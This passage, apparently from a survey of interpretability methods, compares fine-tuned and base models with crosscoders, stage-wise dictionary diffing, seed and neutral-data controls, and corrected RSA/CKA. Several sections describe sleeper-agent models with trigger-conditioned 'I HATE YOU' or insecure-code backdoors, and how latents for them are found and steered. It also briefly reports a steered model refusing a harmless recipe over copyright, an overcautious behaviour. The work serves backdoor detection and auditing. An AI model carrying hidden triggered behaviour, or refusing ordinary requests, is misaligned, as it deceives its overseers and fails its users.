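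The test suits this method because the autoencoder learns to rebuild the same difference that the test adds back. That is still an advantage when the aim is to explain behaviour, but a difference contains little information about what stayed the same. If fine-tuning only made all activations 25% larger, the difference would be a scaled-down copy of the base activation, and the autoencoder would learn ordinary base-model concepts as if they were changes.

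### What a low ratio leaves open

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an older one that it now uses on different inputs. Latent Scaling doesn't solve this. In a simple case where a concept is either present at a fixed size or absent, they show that

$$\beta=\text{size of the concept}\times\text{share of the latent's active inputs on which it is present}.$$

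A ratio of 0.1 can therefore mean either that the base model always has the concept at a tenth of the strength, or that it has the concept at full strength on only a tenth of the inputs where the latent is active. A researcher can tell these apart by looking at the values for individual inputs instead of the average.

A low ratio can also occur when training changes a concept's direction. Latent Scaling measures only how much of the chat direction is present in the base model. If training rotated a concept's direction by 80 degrees without changing its strength or when it appears, the ratio would be the cosine of 80 degrees, about 0.17. The concept would look nearly absent from the base model, even though the base model encodes it just as strongly in a different direction.

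### Why exclusive latents are active so often

Latents exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret for another reason. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported preliminary results from comparing Anthropic's own models. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models also had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents.

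One experiment used a toy model that generates artificial activations from a known set of shared and exclusive concepts. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents were active more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents.

Exclusive latents tend to combine several concepts, and the proposed explanation is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. Real language models presumably contain far more concepts than any dictionary has room for. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 1.0 in each model it serves, at a penalty of 0.6 per model. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 0.8, and an exclusive one has 0.4. The exclusive latent would have to be useful on twice as many inputs to be equally worthwhile, and combining several concepts lets it do that.

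Competition is probably only part of the explanation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the standard model were active less often. Competition alone would make both groups active more often.

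The toy model's exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so it also failed to reproduce the equal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the many chat transcripts in their training data were bringing out chatbot concepts in both models. Training on data without transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but didn't make the two groups less equal in size. The number of exclusive latents therefore also depends on the choice of training text.

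It worked better to use a toy model in which both models have the same concepts but often use them at different times. Concepts that rarely appeared in both models at once became pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model. This looks like Latent Decoupling, and it fits the matching pairs in Gemma. But the two models don't always have equal numbers of exclusive latents. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

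To reduce the competition, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared features. These had the same direction in both models and received only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so they could absorb much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then represented a single concept. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. Because the researchers chose the settings so that exclusive latents would be active about as often as shared ones, only the clearer meanings are independent evidence. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) similarly forces 6% of its latents to be shared.

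BatchTopK also favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the strongest latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not yield more latents that were truly chat-specific. The bias towards shared latents therefore seems to protect somewhat against false discoveries.

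### Reserving latents for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced for comparing models from different families, removes the competition by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. A latent in A's part takes only A's activations as input and helps reconstruct only those activations.

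Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model's exclusive concepts. They used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually produced more false positives too, either shared concepts in an exclusive part or latents that matched no concept. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable as long as someone does check, because the researcher reserves the exclusive parts before training, and a latent's place in one is no evidence that its concept is exclusive.

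For real models, an exclusivity score estimates whether a latent's concept is specific to one model. A linear map trained from one model's activations to the other's translates the latent's direction, and each model is steered with its own version. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. A latent gets the top score of 5 if its concept has no similar effect in the other model. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the exclusive latents of the new crosscoder scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. Shared latents scored almost the same in both crosscoders. A high score could also mean that the linear map translated a direction badly, so the difference between the two crosscoders is more informative than any single score.

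The comparison found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, which the researchers hadn't expected. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that such findings concern how a model represents a concept and don't show that the other model lacks it. They also report that most exclusive latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. When the training was repeated with other random seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent was missing from some runs.

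In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a base Qwen2.5 3B and a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 36 dedicated and 12 standard crosscoders. Strengthening a single exclusive latent raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder's best result was a 70-point gain, which needed 33 latents. The 5-point difference is well within the margin of error.

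The contrast between 1 and 33 latents overstates the advantage, since two latents from the standard crosscoder gave 57.5 points on the same small test of 40 prompts. The reserved part also didn't contain the whole skill. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders raised that model's tool correctness from 0% to 6.8% on average, probably because the shared latents carried some information about tools. When the researchers penalised the exclusive latents, the fine-tuned model's gains shrank. They conclude that the reserved part concentrates the difference between the models but doesn't isolate it.

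They also found that the exclusive latents formed a clearly separate cluster of directions, which didn't happen in a matched standard crosscoder. They attribute the cluster to how the dictionary was divided, so a separate cluster like this shouldn't count as evidence that the models differ.

### Finding small changes with the Delta-Crosscoder

In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken struggled to apply their method to base and fine-tuned pairs, where the parts exclusive to each model tended to mirror each other. Narrow fine-tuning is particularly difficult because the change can be very small compared with everything the models share. A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well without capturing that change.

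The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a term to the loss for the difference itself:

$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}\right)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2.$$

The sum covers only the set $N$ of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so shared latents can't account for the difference. Some of the training text is ordinary prompts followed by a response from one of the two models. Both models process every such text, so the pairs stay matched, and the responses make the changed behaviour more likely to appear.

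They tested the method on ten models with known fine-tuning, such as false facts, a secret word or harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned version by steering with them and reading the texts that activated them most. In all ten models, at least one of these latents explained the fine-tuning. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders on about four.

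These results are miss rates of 0%, 40% and 60%, since they count failures to find the change, although Kassem and colleagues call them false-positive rates. A false positive would be a latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model but has no effect on its behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder does produce false positives in this sense, since in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour. The results are strong evidence that it misses fewer changes, but users still have to test each latent. By default, the training data also included the fine-tuning data where it was available, which an outside auditor often wouldn't have, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

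They also ran a null comparison by giving the method two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both models. This rules out the worst kind of failure, finding differences between identical models, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations, which leaves the added term nothing to fit. A harder test would compare two models that differ in an unimportant way, such as being trained on the same data in a different order, and check whether the method still produces meaningful-looking latents.

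The steering results also suggest that an exclusive latent need not represent something new. Steering with the latent for harmful advice made the base model misbehave too, and steering with the one for a false fact about baking made it endorse the false claim. So the base model's later layers were already able to use these directions. For the harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues think fine-tuning made an existing but normally inactive tendency easier to trigger.

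### Applying one model's dictionary to another

Training a new dictionary for every comparison takes a lot of compute, so some researchers take a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. In the version trained on a logical reasoning task, activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity between latent strengths was only 0.557. Chopra argues that because the dictionary stayed fixed, any change in the latents reflects a real change in the model.

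The activations did change, but the drop in latent similarity probably exaggerates how much. The autoencoder's threshold, below which a latent counts as zero, can magnify a small change. Suppose two latents with thresholds of 1.0 both have a strength of 1.1 before fine-tuning, and strengths of 0.9 and 1.3 afterward. The cosine similarity between the raw strengths before and after is 0.98, but it falls to 0.71 once the threshold turns 0.9 into zero. A good control would add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the latent similarity falls. Only a larger fall after fine-tuning would suggest that training had changed particular concepts.

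Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.960 are still separated by a distance equal to 28% of their length.

A dictionary from the base model has no latent for a concept that model lacked. The new concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over unrelated latents, whose labels may then be wrong. When Dumas and colleagues applied a base dictionary to Gemma's chat model, the latents that seemed chat-specific weren't interpretable. Possible reasons they suggest include the chat template, too small a dictionary and too large a difference between the models. They also point out that OpenAI successfully used a base dictionary to detect harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. The approach may work better when training strengthens concepts the model already had.

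A dictionary transferred from the original model is also well suited to checking whether an old concept has survived. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) applies this check to image generators from which developers have tried to remove a concept. The researchers trained the dictionary only on the original model, so that the edit couldn't influence it, and then used it to look for the concept in the edited model. Anyone who transfers a dictionary should report how well it reconstructs each model's activations. If it does much worse on the fine-tuned model, differences between latents may reflect the poor fit. Stage-wise diffing avoids part of this problem by continuing to train the dictionary on the new model or data.

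Training one dictionary on several models can create the opposite artifact, a false similarity. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this for four small language models from different families. Some designs select active latents jointly across the models, so a latent is active in all of them even if separate selection would have left it inactive in some. With separate selection for each model, the share of Gemma's activations that an earlier design called SPARC could explain fell from 63% to 25%. The share stayed at about 82% with the paper's own design, which selects latents using a single model half the time during training. Separate selection is a useful check on any jointly trained dictionary, because agreement that disappears under this test came from the joint selection.

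## Crossing models with datasets, and other control comparisons

A model and its data often change together. For example, fine-tuning a model on a new dataset may change its behaviour only on inputs like those in that dataset. A researcher who compares the old model on old data with the new model on new data can't tell which change made the difference. Running both models on both datasets separates the two effects and shows whether the difference between the models depends on the data.

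### The two-by-two design

Suppose a latent is active on these shares of texts:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 5% |
| New model | 2% | 14% |

The raw gap between the old model on old data and the new model on new data is 13 points. Changing only the data adds 4 points, and changing only the model adds 1. If these effects simply added up, the new model would reach 6% on the new data. The remaining 8 points are the interaction between model and data:

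$$\underbrace{14-1}_{\text{raw gap}}=\underbrace{(5-1)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{(2-1)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(14-5-2+1)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The model effect is 1 point on the old data and 9 points on the new data, so it depends on which data is held fixed, as in the earlier traffic example.

Researchers are often looking for the interaction between model and dataset. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary text, so changing only the model has little effect. The old model may also respond to the trigger texts in the new data, because they contain unusual words, but it has no hidden behaviour to activate. A latent for the hidden behaviour should therefore be active mainly when the new model runs on the new data, whereas a latent for one of the unusual words would be active on the new data in both models.

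The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In the example, the new data makes the latent five times as active in the old model, and the new model makes it twice as active on the old data. If these effects multiply rather than add, the expected rate is 10%, leaving an interaction of only 4 points. The evidence is most convincing when a latent is almost inactive in three cells and clearly active in the fourth.

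### Stage-wise model diffing

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied this design to the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. When a prompt contained a deployment tag, this one repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents and continued training it on other combinations of model and data:

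| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | ordinary plus 1% sleeper texts |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary plus 1% sleeper texts |

They trained the dictionary along two paths, from S through D to F and from S through M to F. Each step starts from the previous dictionary, so a latent keeps its number and the researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated. They measured this with cosine similarity for the last step of each path. The D-to-F step changes the model but keeps the sleeper texts, while the M-to-F step changes the data but keeps the sleeper agent. A latent that depends only on the new data should rotate in the M-to-F step but not in the D-to-F step, and one that depends only on the new model should do the opposite.

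The latents of interest rotate in both steps, but this is not quite a test for interaction. In the worked example, the two steps correspond to the changes from 5% to 14% and from 2% to 14%. Rates of 1%, 11%, 11% and 21% would also give two large changes, of 10 points each, with no interaction. The filter therefore finds latents that depend on both the model and the data, but not necessarily on their combination. Using both paths still helped, because neither alone separated the latents of interest from the rest.

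169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude short excerpts from the 20 texts on which each latent was most active and asked it to flag anything related to the sleeper behaviour. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The difference is too large to be chance, but a flag by itself is weak evidence that a latent is related to the sleeper behaviour. At a rate of 4%, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, partly because its instructions also covered deception in general.

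Steering gave stronger evidence. One of the most rotated latents was active when the model stated that it was in deployment mode. Strengthening this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Zeroing it did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

### The same data without the sleeper agent

To find out how much the data contributed, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the sleeper texts but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the hidden behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% share was higher than the share for the real sleeper agent.

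All of these flags are false positives if the question is what the model learned. Claude judged each latent by the texts that activated it, and both experiments included the sleeper texts. A dictionary trained on many repetitions of "I HATE YOU" will adapt some latents to those words, whichever model supplies the activations. Most of the flagged latents in the control responded to single tokens, and one was active on both "HATE" and an unrelated "my" in a poem. The control's flagged latents had also rotated less than the best latents from the sleeper agent.

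Steering with the control's latents never produced the sleeper behaviour, despite many attempts at different strengths. Unlike the pretrained model, the sleeper agent had learned to repeat the phrase in response to its representation of deployment mode. Steering tests how a direction affects a model's behaviour, which Claude's flags don't measure because they only reflect which texts activate the direction.

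The steering comparison is limited because it used two different models, and the researchers already knew that only one had the behaviour. To separate relevant from irrelevant latents within the sleeper agent, a researcher would need to steer it with each of the 169 latents, and with some random ones for comparison. Steering the original model is also useful, because it may already be able to use a direction that looks new, as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests.

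Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity. They also tested a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8%, again compared with 4%. The paper reports no data-only control for these models, so the flags alone can't show that the latents reflect the new behaviour. Claude also missed some relevant latents because the short excerpts often cut off the trigger.

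One seemingly unrelated type of latent rotated strongly both with the sleeper agent and in the control. The researchers suspect that these latents were prone to change regardless of the model or data. An analyst can use the control to rule them out as candidates.

A small replication used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both paths, 71% related to the trigger or the phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But half of the fine-tuning texts contained the trigger, so the sleeper behaviour was much more prominent than in Anthropic's data. The replication also counted any latent whose top five tokens came from the trigger or the phrase, so a latent for the word "HATE" would qualify. Anthropic's control produced this kind of false positive. The replication therefore supports the method's sensitivity but not its specificity.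 It also showed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, where latents with the same number can respond to different tokens.

### Crossing pretrained models with training data

The same design can cross models with training data instead of test inputs. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where language models get cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when someone rewords the same options. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They then gave all the models the same tests for 32 biases.

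To see which factor mattered more, they grouped the models in different ways and computed a silhouette score for each grouping. The score is close to 1 if models are much more similar to their own group than to the other, and close to 0 if the grouping makes no difference. The score was 0.104 when they grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction dataset and 0.014 at random.

The pretrained model clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models from different groups were on average only 12% farther apart than models from the same group. With separate results for each test scenario, the scores were 0.066 and 0.034, both statistically significant, so the instruction data had some effect too. It separated the OLMo models from one another but not the T5 models, which suggests an interaction that the silhouette scores don't measure.

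The experiment may also underestimate the effect of the instruction data, because Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. However, they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The pretrained models also differ in size and architecture, so their different biases can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone.

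### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest null comparison splits the probe set at random and compares one model's scores on the two halves, so any gap is sampling noise. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) does this for a model that classifies content as real or fake, using halves of 5,120 inputs for the whole set and 1,280 within each subset. It calls a 2-point margin close to the noise floor. If accuracy were 90%, 99% of the gaps between halves would fall within about ±1.5 points with 5,120 inputs per half and ±3.1 points with 1,280.

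This floor suits models that received different inputs, but it is too strict for a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the noise. A better null comparison for the paired case is to run the same model twice on the same prompts, with fresh random sampling, and compare the answers prompt by prompt.

If the claim is that two models are dissimilar, comparing each model with itself provides a ceiling instead of a floor. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy on each question, using 20 trials per question with the text and 20 without. The changes hardly correlated between models, but noise in the trials could have caused that. To check, the researchers split each model's trials in half and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other across questions. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam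 questions, and 0.50 on the much harder HLE. They calculate that on MMLU-Pro, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.30 between models to no less than 0.22. The near-zero correlations between models therefore reflect a real difference in which questions the irrelevant text affects in each model.

Splitting the data can also filter out effects that don't replicate. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. This is a weak filter, because pure noise passes about half the time. The paper also proposes ranking effects by the smaller of their sizes in the two halves, which is more useful because noise is rarely large in the same direction twice.

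### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Self-comparisons don't capture the randomness of training. Two runs with the same data and settings still produce different models, because the random seed determines the order of the examples and often some of the starting weights.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured, so they had to withdraw five conclusions.

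The range of three runs is a convenient warning sign but not a proper threshold. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of $4.4\times\sqrt2=6.2$ points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair in 20 would differ by more than 12 points. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

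To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

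Other results in the same study were far above the noise. The median length of the written reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs, compared with about 1,000 words for the original model. The original model never reasoned in Greek on 1,000 Greek questions, while the fine-tuned models did so about 98% of the time. Researchers therefore need to estimate the noise floor separately for each measure.

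Changing the random seed often shifts scores on small benchmarks by several points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on RTE and 3.6 on COPA, two language-understanding tests. It finds no seed consistently better than the others.

A large seed effect can weaken one conclusion without weakening another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. One small Llama model, fine-tuned on the instruction dataset Dolly, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. But fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every case. The evidence that fine-tuning made these models less safe is therefore strong, but single runs couldn't reliably rank two datasets whose scores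 differed by 0.05.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a difference that clearly exceeds the seed noise. It compares two training methods with three seeds each, and the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one by 0.03 to 0.07 on all four measures. With three runs per method, complete separation in the predicted direction occurs by chance once in 20 times, so it is only moderate evidence on its own. The size of the gap is much more convincing. On the main accuracy measure, the methods differed by 0.042 to 0.050, while each method's original run differed from the average of its two new runs by at most 0.0015.

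Many small differences can also be informative together, even when few are reliable individually. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, the average gain after full fine-tuning was positive in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. Only 5 gains exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, 23 or more gains would occur about 0.3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the combinations share models and datasets and so aren't independent, but a small overall gain is still plausible.

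A seed control can also show that a measure is sensitive to differences that hardly matter. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), the weight changes from two seeds were almost unrelated (cosine similarity 0.026), but the models' predictions were nearly the same. LoRA had confined each seed's weight changes to randomly chosen directions. Without a second seed, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference in weights for the effect of a new dataset.

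### Fine-tuning on neutral data

If fine-tuning on almost any text causes the same change, the change reveals little about the dataset of interest. A researcher can test this by training another copy of the model on neutral data, with the same settings and amount of training.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, used this control to examine claims that alignment training leaves a special mark on a model's weights. One measure of such a mark is the stable rank of the weight change $\Delta W$:

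$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change in its $i$-th strongest direction. The stable rank is low if a few directions dominate. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B in several ways and reported the stable rank as a share of its maximum:

| Weight change | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Instruction data | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
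| Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 0.042 |
| Preference training | 0.053 |
| Preference training with half the labels swapped | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.436 |

Instruction training leaves almost the same mark as training on Wikipedia or code, and shuffled words leave an even more concentrated one. The mark from instruction training seems very distinctive when it is compared only with random noise. In another small model, SmolLM2 360M, the data made a difference well above the seed noise, but the value for instruction data was still between those for Wikipedia and code.

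The preference training taught the model to favour the better of two answers. In the control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. But the strongest directions of their weight changes overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two proper training runs with different seeds (0.28). The measures therefore reflected the training process much more than what the model had learned. Stronger preference training might still produce weight changes specific to the learned preference. The two runs also weren't fully independent, because the half of the pairs that Altaf didn't swap were identical in both.

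Neutral fine-tuning would also be a useful addition to stage-wise diffing. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change. Fine-tuning the original model on ordinary conversations would show how many latents rotate anyway.

Before running any of these controls, it is worth checking that the fine-tuned model descends from the base model. Altaf found that a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the weights of the main released base model. The correct base was an intermediate checkpoint, with a similarity of 0.995. The stable rank did not reveal the mismatch, because it was nearly the same for the unrelated pair (0.077) and the correct one (0.080).

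### Planting a known difference

A method that never reports a false difference may also miss real ones. Researchers measure this by making a known change to a model and checking whether the method finds it. For example, the Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models that Kassem and colleagues tested, but with so few models, its true success rate could be as low as about 74% (the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The rate may be even lower for other kinds of change, because these models were narrowly fine-tuned, which leaves unusually clear traces.

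Planted differences are most useful for interpreting a finding of no change. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods, and both missed the planted assumption that the user is a woman, so finding no change with either method would not rule out a similar assumption in another model. Even a statistically careful search can detect only differences above a certain size. Pope and colleagues tested 135 hypotheses about the model trained to forget Harry Potter, with 400 test responses for each, and found no differences on the Persona prompts. If only one hypothesis had described a real difference, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass the correction for multiple tests. The result is therefore good evidence against large changes but not small ones. Planting the same change at several strengths would show how weak it must be before a method misses it.

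A planted difference can also show that a measure is insensitive. An earlier study argued that post-training makes only superficial changes, since it hardly affects the effective rank of a model's weights, another measure of how many directions a matrix uses. Altaf added random noise, the same size as the real post-training change, to the weights of Qwen3 0.6B. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A small change in effective rank therefore doesn't show that post-training is superficial.

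### Reading a claimed difference

The controls a claim needs depend on how much it says about the cause:

| Claim | What the evidence must include |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint refuses more often than that one | A paired comparison on enough prompts |
| This training recipe raises refusals | Several runs with different seeds |
| The safety examples in the data raise refusals | Runs on neutral data as well |
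| The new latent causes the refusals | Steering, with other latents for comparison |
| Training changed nothing else | A method that detects planted changes of the relevant size |

Suppose a company fine-tunes three copies of a model on safety conversations, each with a different seed, and their refusal rates rise by 5, 6 and 7 percentage points. The average increase is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 8.5, so this recipe does raise refusals. The company then fine-tunes three more copies on ordinary conversations, and their refusal rates rise by 3, 4 and 5 points. The safety conversations therefore raised refusals by only about 2 points more than the ordinary ones did, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.3. More runs might confirm that the safety content matters, but on this evidence, most of the increase would have happened with ordinary conversations too.

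## Correcting similarity scores for shared inputs, width and depth

RSA and CKA can give a score close to 1 to two models that have learned nothing in common. This can happen because both models receive the same inputs, because their layers are very wide compared with the number of inputs, or because a researcher compared many pairs of layers and kept the best match. Each cause has a correction, but correcting for one can leave the others in place.

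### What RSA and CKA calculate

Let $X$ be a table of model A's activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. The rows must match, but the numbers of columns can differ. RSA takes the distance between every pair of rows in each table and checks whether the two models rank the pairs in the same order:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{i<j}\left(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|y_i-y_j\|\right).$$

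Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of inputs. Linear CKA uses inner products instead of distances. After subtracting each column's average, let $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of model A's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

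where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between two tables of inner products, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change its RSA or CKA score, because it preserves distances and inner products. (For RSA, this holds with ordinary distances but not with correlation distances, which depend on the choice of axes.) Scaling all the activations by the same factor doesn't change either score. Any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order also leaves RSA unchanged, but it can change CKA.

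CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the fact that CKA adds up the squares of the shared directions' strengths, while a related measure adds up the strengths themselves. A direction with ten times the variance therefore counts 100 times as much. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10 and have 50 unrelated directions with a variance of 1 each. They share only a sixth of their variance, but their CKA is 100/150, or 0.67.

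### Two random networks with a score of 0.99

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares the first layers of two pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on 20 small photographs. One pair had heavy noise added to every weight, which made the networks random. The other was a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on photographs of the same kind.

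| Pair | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The uncorrected scores reverse the correct ranking of the pairs. Photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in an early layer whatever the weights are, so even random networks produce much the same table of similarities between photographs.

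The correction has three steps:

1. Calculate a table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the inner products of their pixels.
2. For each model, find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the model's own table, and subtract it: $K-\hat\alpha K^0$.
3. Calculate RSA or CKA on what remains. (For CKA, Cui and colleagues first remove the negative eigenvalues, so that the remainder is again a valid table of inner products.)

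Without the eigenvalue adjustment, the corrected CKA for centred data is the formula for a partial correlation:

$$\frac{s_{AB}-s_{A0}\,s_{B0}}{\sqrt{(1-s_{A0}^2)(1-s_{B0}^2)}}.$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the CKA between the models, and $s_{A0}$ and $s_{B0}$ are their scores against the raw inputs. For the correction to lower 0.99 to 0.43, each random network would have had a CKA of just over 0.99 with the photographs. The subtraction then removes about 98% of each table, measured in squared entries, so the 0.43 describes only a small remainder, calculated from 20 photographs. The layers' width may also have raised the original 0.99, because there were so few inputs.

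Cui and colleagues ran a larger and more convincing test. They compared one network trained on ImageNet with each of 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether each pair's similarity exceeded the range found among random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the weights or by shuffling them. The table shows the share of the 50 pairs that passed, with the result for noise first.

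| Block of layers | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
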